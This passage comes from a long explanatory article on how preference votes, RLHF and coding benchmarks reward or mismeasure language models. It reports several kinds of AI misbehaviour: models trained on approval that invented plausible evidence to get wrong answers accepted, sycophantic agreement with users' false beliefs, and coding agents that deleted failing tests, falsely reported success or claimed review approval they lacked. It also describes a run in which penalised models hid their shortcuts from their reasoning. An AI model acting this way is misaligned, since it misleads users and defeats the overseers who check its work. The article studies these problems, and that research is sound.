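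Adjusting for loading time has the same weakness. In Scale AI's data, Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on harder prompts. On those prompts, part of the wait was time spent producing a better answer, so removing the effect of the wait can also remove some of the benefit.

A single coefficient also applies the same correction to every request. In Search Arena the length coefficient was 0.334 overall but 0.156 on factual lookups, where people wanted short answers. Applying the overall figure to lookups would penalise length about twice as heavily as those votes justify. In August 2025 Arena stopped using style control by default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects in search.

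Whether to adjust the rating depends on what the developer wants to know. The raw rating is better for predicting which model people will choose, because real users will see the length and the lists. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a related point about language models used as judges in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. If the aim is to match human preferences, removing a feature that people also value can widen the gap between the judge and the people. An adjusted rating is probably better for comparing substance, but randomised tests would be better still. Researchers could show voters the same content at two lengths and see how the votes change. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials.

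A more serious limitation is that the regression has no variable for correctness, flattery or misplaced confidence. If two 200-word answers have identical formatting but one includes an invented statistic, all four style differences are zero. If voters find the statistic persuasive, their votes raise the adjusted score of the model that invented it, just as they would for a real improvement. The score also still reflects people's liking for answers that agree with them. "Style-controlled" therefore means only that the rating excludes the estimated effects of the listed features.

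Adding a variable for correctness would require someone to establish which answer was correct in each battle, and a developer with that information would already have a task signal. Arena has started to measure some of these failures separately from votes. Its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, uses records of agents at work to track unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have completed work.

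### When training rewards approval

Training a model on people's approval can teach it which errors they accept. Wen and colleagues tested this by measuring how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote short programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each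 one. The students could run the program and write their own tests, and the researchers paid bonuses for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
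| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Evaluators approved of the trained models more often mainly because they accepted more wrong answers. With the second reward on the reading task, they judged the trained model's answers less accurately than if they had tossed a coin.

The researchers looked for other explanations. Evaluators hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. When the researchers trained models with correctness itself as the reward, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far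 less often. This comparison is the best evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The trained reading models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. In one example, the model backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the handful of tests an evaluator was likely to try. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

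The evaluators had three minutes to read a 5,000-token passage that takes about 15 minutes to read properly. With more time they would surely have caught more errors, although arena voters are in much the same position. The programming result is also weaker evidence about preferences than it first appears. The researchers had too few human judgements, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This automatic check matched people's verdicts nearly as well as two people matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but a developer who trains on a few simple unit tests could get the same result without any preference data.

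Both models are also small and old by now, so the numbers are not reliable estimates for current assistants. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a related effect by comparing a model before and after RLHF. The share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague hedges, unverified claims and "paltering", which means using true statements to give a false impression. These measurements of the answers' language support the claim that approval can reward misleading language, but they don't show how many readers would be fooled, which is why Wen and colleagues' experiment is so useful.

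### Do experts vote differently?

One remedy is to ask people who know the subject, as *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did for questions about scientific literature. It began with 102 researchers across four broad fields and eventually collected more than 20,000 votes. Both models in a comparison received the same retrieved papers, and the platform removed most formatting from their answers. Each standard deviation of length was worth about 24 rating points (a coefficient of 0.141), compared with 43 in Chatbot Arena. The researchers also preferred answers whose citations supported the claims, whereas general users of Search Arena barely distinguished supporting citations from irrelevant ones.

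This comparison suggests that expertise helps, but it can't show how much. SciArena's questions and answer formats differed from those of the other arenas. Its answers may also have varied less in length, which would lower the coefficient even if its voters had the same tastes as voters in the other arenas.

Appearances also influence people who judge scientific answers. In *OmniScientist* (2025), an account of a research system for human and AI scientists, answers with more citations consistently received higher preference scores, even when they included little about each source. Answers that discussed a few important works often lost. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that people preferred a wider variety of citations but fewer in total, and penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list. The two findings may be compatible,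 because the 2026 analysis estimated the effects of several features separately, including length, while the earlier one compared whole answers, in which more citations probably went with broader coverage. Length was a strong predictor of votes in the 2026 analysis, with an estimated effect of 21.4 points on the win rate.

General education also differs from expertise. Of Scale AI's users, 88.6% had been to college and more than half had an advanced or professional qualification, yet they favoured longer answers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could all program, but they accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Voters seem to need the knowledge, time and tools to check the particular answer.

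Miroyan and colleagues asked three experts to judge 100 of the Search Arena comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If experts and users each independently picked the better answer 80% of the time, they would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. The result is therefore consistent with both groups being equally reliable, but also with experts being right more than 80% of the time and users less. With at most 100 comparisons, the margin of error is at least nine points either way. The experts were also judging answers to other people's questions, so some users may have had good reasons to disagree with them.

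On Arena, the person who writes a prompt also votes on the answers. The Expert leaderboard counts only votes on the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this leaderboard with the general one, using style-controlled ratings from December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost tied on general prompts, at 1,460 and 1,465, but scored 1,545 and 1,440 on expert prompts. The expert gap corresponds to Claude winning about 65% of votes between the two. Models that reason before answering typically gained 15 points on expert prompts, while the others typically lost nine.

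The expert leaderboard shows that models can nearly tie in general votes and still differ greatly for people with difficult work. Because its questions are different as well as its voters, it doesn't show that specialists would vote differently from other people on the same answers.

### What votes capture that fixed tests miss

Votes also contain information that an answer key lacks. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, argues that open voting brings in fresh and varied questions from real use. In Search Arena, only 19.3% of prompts were factual lookups, the kind a short-answer test covers. The rest included requests for recommendations, analysis, guidance and creative writing, in about 70 languages. More than a fifth of the conversations had several turns.

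Many such requests have no single correct answer, and the user may not have stated everything they wanted. Someone who asks for a weekend itinerary may care most about avoiding long walks but mention it only after seeing the answer. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the original user knows the intent behind the prompt. Arena's *FAQ* argues more broadly that evaluation should reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion".

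Users do vote for substance when they can notice it. When Miroyan and colleagues entered a model without web access in Search Arena, it did significantly worse than models that could search the web. In general chat, their search model did about as well as an ordinary one overall and better on factual lookups. Voters can often tell when an answer is out of date or misses the point, even if they don't open the citations.

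Peter Gostev argued in a 2026 conference talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, that rising benchmark scores don't show whether models satisfy expert users, produce good work when quality is hard to specify, or reject questions that rest on a false premise. Preference votes measure the first two well if the voters are the people who need the work. They are less reliable for the third, because a user who believes the premise may prefer the model that accepts it.

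## Why do people reward agreement, and how does training amplify it?

Users' preference for answers that accept their premises appears in the data developers train on. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views, then fitted a regression that predicted people's choices from all the features together. When two answers were alike in truthfulness and the other features, people tended to prefer the one that matched the user's views.

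The effect was modest. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the strongest, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. People also rewarded truthfulness. The regression controlled for truthfulness using GPT-4's judgements, so if GPT-4 missed that some agreeing answers were also more accurate, part of the effect of accuracy would have been attributed to agreement.

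Voters may reward agreement because they share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is true. They may also find that answer kinder, even if they know it is wrong. But a well-written wrong answer can also persuade people with no stake in the question. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of them, one that explained the error and one that agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers, who were not the mistaken users and couldn't look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

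The preference model (a reward model) used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. It scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time, although those two replies also differed in style, since the agreeing one was polished and the correction was curt.

### How training turns a small preference into a large one

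Shapira and colleagues worked out when a reward of this kind makes a model more sycophantic. They start from an idealised version of RLHF, in which training reweights each of the starting model's answers by a factor of e^(reward/β). This factor can be written as e^(s × reward), where s = 1/β is the strength of training.

Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and give each possible answer an agreement value of 1 if it endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

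change in agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(s × reward)) / average of e^(s × reward),

where the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers. The denominator is always positive, so training raises agreement on that prompt exactly when the covariance is positive. In other words, agreement grows if the answers that training favours most are disproportionately agreeing ones.

If p is the share of answers that agree at the start, the formula becomes

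change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀),

where m₁ is the average of e^(s × reward) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among corrections.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. The reward model gives every agreeing answer 1.0 and every correction 0.5, and the training strength is 2. Then m₁ = e² ≈ 7.39 and m₀ = e¹ ≈ 2.72. The agreeing answers' weight is 0.3 × 7.39 ≈ 2.22 and the corrections' weight is 0.7 × 2.72 ≈ 1.90, so the new share of agreement is

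2.22 / (2.22 + 1.90) ≈ 54%.

With a strength of 4, the same half-point gap would raise it to 76%.

The factor p(1 − p) keeps the increase in agreement small when the model almost never or almost always agrees to begin with. If it had endorsed a particular falsehood only 1% of the time before training, training at strength 2 would have raised that to 2.7%.

When training is weak, the change is roughly s × p(1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting), so its direction depends only on which group has the higher average reward. Under stronger training, the exponential gives extra weight to the best-scored answers in each group, so comparing averages can give the wrong direction.

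### From votes to rewards

A reward model learns how differently to score agreement and correction from mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. A pair of agreeing answers can teach it which is better written, but not whether agreement should score higher than correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore look only at mixed pairs. They convert the agreeing answer's share of the votes in each pair into log-odds, then average across pairs. If the average is positive, the reward model will give agreeing answers a higher mean score than correcting ones.

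The half-point gap in the example means that agreeing answers win 62% of such votes. A smaller advantage can still matter. The largest that Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature was six percentage points, which means winning 56% of the votes, or log-odds of about 0.24. At strength 2, that would raise agreement from 30% to 41%.

Because the average is over log-odds, a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is blatant flattery and wins 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of the votes, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so very weak training would reduce it. At strength 2, however, training would raise agreement from 30% to about 46%, because it would favour the mild answers and almost eliminate the blatant ones. Voters' dislike of obvious flattery therefore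 gives little protection against the subtler kind.

All this assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes. When it doesn't, the votes can favour agreement while the fitted reward favours correction, as Shapira and colleagues show with a constructed case of four answers. They also prove that the reward will still favour agreement if the votes favour it strongly enough relative to the size of the reward model's errors.

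### Do real reward models lean this way?

Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief to each. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

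On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. The share was similar across the three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user offered a guess.

The researchers then split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-n sampling to a different model. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because what the reward favoured among one model's answers predicted the behaviour of another model.

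The 30–40% figure is less reliable. The instruction to support the user probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Some of the measured lean toward agreement may therefore come from reward models giving encouraging prose higher scores. These reward models also scored correction above agreement on most prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on the size of the score differences and on which prompts the developer uses. In the one pair of models the researchers compared, the version trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version without it.

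Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that optimizing for a preference model could either increase or reduce sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback on users' work increasingly matched the users' own opinions, and the model repeated their mistakes more often. But when the team used best-of-n sampling with the same preference model on an earlier Claude model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined. That decline can be explained if the direction of the effect depends on the reward and the starting model, but not if preference training always increases sycophancy.

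Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited comparison data and a training procedure that reaches the exact optimum. Developers have neither, and over-optimisation can add errors of its own. The formulas are therefore better suited to predicting the direction of a change than its size.

### Does it matter who judges?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that rewards favour sycophancy more when people judge answers to their own prompts, as they do in arenas, than when strangers judge the answers. Someone who writes a prompt based on a misconception will tend to favour the answer that repeats it, whereas an independent judge may not share the misconception.

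*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer in three preference datasets validated the user's claims, and whether those claims were sound. The last two columns below give the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

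| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to an open voting site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of differing values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The last column fits the conjecture fairly well. When a user made an unsound moral claim, Arena voters strongly favoured validation, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. For example, a user might want to hear that reading a partner's messages was justified.

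But the datasets also differ in many other ways, including the prompts, the instructions and the models that wrote the answers. In Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, compared with 52% in Chatbot Arena, so its annotators less often had a more agreeable answer to choose. A cleaner test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and strangers judge the same answers.

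Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they like agreement in general. That is a fair reading of the votes, but a reward model trained on many conversations with well-informed users can still learn to treat agreement as a sign of quality, and then reward agreement with users who are mistaken.

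Using independent judges would not remove every shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that judges who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction. Developers often check labels by measuring how much the judges agree, which does not catch errors the judges share.

Replacing human judges with a model is not enough to stop training from rewarding agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each of 20 such rubrics, and on 20 that favoured the opposite value, using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a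 prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

After 1,000 steps, models trained on the first kind of rubric agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the second kind. The gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500, and was still growing when training ended. The researchers had picked values likely to cause the problem; among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can reward agreement, but it doesn't measure how often developers' rubrics do.

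### How much was there before preference training?

Shapira and colleagues' formulas explain how training changes a model's existing rate of agreement, but not where that rate came from. Earlier studies gave conflicting answers, partly because they measured different behaviours. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy, from giving the model a description of the user to asking it "Are you sure?" None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people see the answers as sycophantic.

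Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared two of these behaviours in 13 versions of open models, from base models through fine-tuning and preference training to release. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model gave to each option.

In the first test, the prompt contained a claim, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already gave an answer more weight when the prompt claimed it was right, and a professor's claim had more effect than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training mostly preserved this difference. It also made the models much more confident in their own answers, so a suggestion that shifted the probabilities as much as before changed fewer final answers. A low rate of changed answers can therefore reflect confidence more than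 independence, and the same confidence makes a model's wrong answers harder to correct.

In the second test, the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" and gave no reason. The base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, at every level of confidence. When the user named a wrong alternative instead, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

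Post-trained models already gave way in this way after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The effect of preference training then depended on the recipe. It reduced the behaviour in the Tülu 3 models but increased it at each stage in the OLMo 2 models. This complicates the common account that people's votes cause sycophancy, but not the amplification theory, which allows preference training to either increase or reduce whatever behaviour fine-tuning has produced. Yao and colleagues did not measure the rewards, so their data can't show whether the theory predicts which recipe would increase the behaviour and which would reduce it. Their main experiments also covered only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

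### Sycophancy depends on the task

Recent models hardly ever abandon simple facts. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight of them with reasoning switched off. A scripted user asked a question and then pressed for a particular answer three times. The table shows how often the models adopted that answer by the end, excluding conversations in which they agreed from the start.

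| What the user pressed for | Conversations in which the model gave way |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a simple factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| An exact value for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that takes many clues to refute | 29.7% |
| Endorsement of a personal choice | 77.0% |

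The type of task explained far more of the variation than the choice of model did, and the user's wording explained almost none of it. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked slightly less well than plain repetition.

On the hard puzzles, models mostly gave way when they couldn't reliably solve the problem. They gave way in 35.5% of conversations about those puzzles, but in only 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve. When the researchers set two of the models to maximum reasoning effort, both solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never gave way on them, down from 19.2% of conversations for one model and 12.5% for the other. Training that makes a model better at checkable problems should therefore also remove some sycophancy.

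Extra reasoning is likely to help less with personal choices, which have no answer to check. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of endorsing users' choices fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%. Some of these endorsements may have been reasonable, since users are entitled to make their own choices. But developers have no task signal for these conversations, so they have to rely on somebody's judgement of what a good answer is.

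Context can also increase agreement after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, as an assistant with memory might. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A developer who tests a model without such profiles may underestimate how sycophantic it will be in use.

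### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement, the obvious remedy is to subtract something for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt:

penalty = (1/s) × ln(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if that number is negative. In the example with a training strength of 2, the penalty is ½ × ln(7.39 / 2.72) = 0.5. Agreeing answers then score 0.5, the same as corrections, and the share of agreement returns to 30%. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is the closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty leaves the ranking within each group alone, so training can still teach the model to write clearer corrections.

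The penalty has limits even in theory. It only brings agreement back to the starting model's 30%, so any sycophancy in that model remains. It should also apply only where the user is wrong, since otherwise it would teach the model to contradict people who are right. A developer therefore needs to know which prompts contain false beliefs, and on those prompts already has something close to a task signal.

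The developer also needs an automatic detector of agreement. It will make mistakes, for example when an answer supports a belief by leaving out the evidence against it, and training will tend to produce answers that exploit those mistakes. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single average penalty for all prompts. They did not train a model with either version.

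Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried something similar in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to recognise sycophantic answers, and subtracted its score from the reward. Then they asked a model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 attempts. As the number of attempts grew, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely under the ordinary reward but less closely under the penalised one. They left the question of whether the penalty worsens other qualities for later work, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

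### Taking agreement out of the reward model

A cleaner solution would be a reward model that doesn't favour agreement. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking, on questions where the model had already given the right answer its highest score. When a user's wrong suggestion was added to the prompt, the models scored the wrong answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases.

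Fein and colleagues tried to remove this bias by editing the reward models' internal activity. They averaged the activity for examples with a given feature, subtracted the average for examples without it, and deleted the resulting direction from the model's calculations. This reduced biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty, with little loss of overall accuracy. The results for agreement were inconsistent, and the edit could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This is to be expected if agreement is often a real sign of a good answer, as the preference data suggest.

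Other methods have done better under easier conditions. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) and *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) both report reward models that resist sycophantic cues, but in both cases the researchers had planted the cues in the training data. In the second paper, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47% in the worst case, slightly below the 49% from random scoring. A planted cue is probably easier to separate from quality than agreement that occurs naturally in conversation.

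Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, changed the training reward. They wrote two opposing sets of evidence for each question and had a supposed authority insist on one side. Their reward had separate terms for resisting the pressure, following the evidence supplied, taking the position that evidence supported and getting facts right, and it subtracted points for hedging and for echoing the authority. Because the evidence did not always support the same side, a model could not earn a high reward through stubbornness alone.

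Early runs failed in a different way, as the model gave short, noncommittal answers of fewer than 60 tokens. The researchers prevented this with a round of fine-tuning beforehand and a stronger KL penalty. Sycophancy then fell on their own measures in all five base models. Those measures rely on the same language model that supplied the training reward, so they are weak evidence by themselves. SycophancyEval, a set of prompts from Sharma and colleagues, is a better test because it includes kinds of pressure that the training did not. On that test, the tendency to adopt a user's wrong answer fell by up to 17 points. Like the agreement penalty, though, the method requires training prompts for which the developer already knows which answer the evidence supports.

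## What does a task benchmark reward, and what does it leave out?

A developer who already knows the right answer can reward it directly. The main attraction of such a task signal is that the style of the response doesn't affect the reward. For example, a program that checks whether the final number is 77 returns the same result whether the text around the number is warm, curt, padded or flattering.

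According to Epoch AI, the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified checks a model's patch with two sets of tests. The first set failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passed on the old code and should still pass, which catches patches that break something else.

A pass shows that the code gave the expected results on the tested inputs. Over hundreds of tasks, pass rates can separate models quite sharply. Models A and B from the opening example repaired 290 and 330 of 500 faults. If they were equally able, luck would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred comparisons. A larger benchmark reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the answers have leaked, the tests are faulty or the tasks are the wrong ones.

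### Leaked answers

A model can pass a test because its training data included the answer. Researchers call this contamination, and it is hard to avoid when tasks come from public sources. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from open-source projects, so the bugs and their accepted fixes are on the web, where AI developers collect training text.

Even a small leak can matter. Suppose a model can solve 60% of tasks it has never seen and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the benchmark. Its score will be

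0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%.

A four-point gain on a benchmark is enough to reverse the ranking of two close models, but memorised answers don't help a user with a new problem.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company found contamination and design faults in SWE-bench Verified and concluded that the benchmark no longer gave a meaningful signal about software skill. OpenAI then recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited the successor too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

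### Tests that are too strict or too weak

The audit began with an automatic filter that used each task's instructions, tests and model attempts to flag 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while the engineers found 249, or 34.1%.

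Some tests failed correct work because they required details that were not in the instructions. A test might call a function by a particular name when any name would have done. Some instructions left out a requirement that the hidden tests enforced, or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%.

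These numbers also cast doubt on the 80.3% pass rate. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of the top score came from broken tasks. On the engineers' count, it was at least 14.4 points. Weak tests account for at most 4.1 of those 7.7 points, or 9.4 of the 14.4, so models must also have passed some tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions. They may have inferred the missing requirement from the surrounding code. They may also have seen the original repair in training, in which case part of the score comes from contamination.

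Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, partly because the projects' maintainers had merged the original repairs. OpenAI explains that this is poor protection because people write the tests that accompany a repair to validate that one change, often after a long discussion, not to judge every other way of making it. The answer-format failures in RSI Arena were a cruder case of the same problem.

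If a test is too strict, good work can go unrewarded, and the model learns less from the task. A weak test rewards incomplete work, which the model will then learn to produce more often.

### Would the project accept the code?

Even a thorough test checks only what code does, but a project's maintainers also need to be able to read and change it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

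Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24 points below test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%, which puts the adjusted merge rate at about 32%. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

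Many of the rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. But maintainers also rejected patches that passed the tests yet broke other code or did not fix the reported fault. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of tasks, 60 and 61 out of 95, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. A team that chose between them on test scores would have missed a difference that mattered to the people who had to maintain the code.

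The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not present the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The review was lenient in another respect, though, since METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. All five models are now old. METR saw signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when only models that had been the best available at release were counted. The 24-point gap is therefore a poor guide to a model released in late 2026. The distinction between passing the tests and being ready to merge is likely to last longer, because the tests still don't check for readability.

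### Models that exploit the grader

All these errors could occur even if a model attempted the task as intended. Training can also teach a model to raise its score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In software, one of the simplest ways to do this is to delete a failing test.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for such behaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from work at the research laboratory Transluce. In around 2% of them, the agent severely misrepresented its success. One agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It deleted a failing test, mentioned the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests. In a similar share of sessions, the agent severely evaded monitoring, for example by claiming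 approval that a review agent had not given.

At a rate of two per cent, a developer who runs a dozen sessions a day would meet a severe case of overselling about every four days. The sessions can't show what caused the behaviour. One would expect it from training that rewards a clean test run, but a model could also learn to oversell from people's preference for good news.

In the deleted-test case, the agent's reasoning included information that the agent concealed in its summary. An obvious remedy is to monitor the reasoning during training and subtract points whenever the model discusses a shortcut.

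### The Gemini 4 Argon result

Google tried this remedy by accident in a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for shortcuts in that run also applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

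| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | 61% less frequent |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | 26% more frequent |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

The 61% figure counts words, so it doesn't measure the change in cheating, or even in openly discussed cheating. A model can use far fewer of those words while still mentioning most of its shortcuts. Suppose the run began with 100 hacks in a fixed number of answers, and that hacks grew in line with the associated features, to 126. Unmentioned hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth, from about 89 to 80.

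In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but it isn't evidence that the penalty increased hacking, which may have grown in both runs. Google analysed these runs retrospectively, so they are less conclusive than an experiment with several runs of each kind.

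The task check still rewarded the shortcut, and the penalty applied to writing about it, so the model could keep the reward and avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. A developer who finds that a model is gaming a check therefore has to fix the check, for example by restoring the original test files before grading so that deleting a test brings no reward. The developer should also leave the reasoning out of the reward, because the reasoning is one of the few places where the next shortcut might show up. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

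Training may make a model's reasoning less revealing even when it penalises only the final answer. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, reports that in small artificial tasks, penalising a model for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT).

### Tasks unlike the ones users bring

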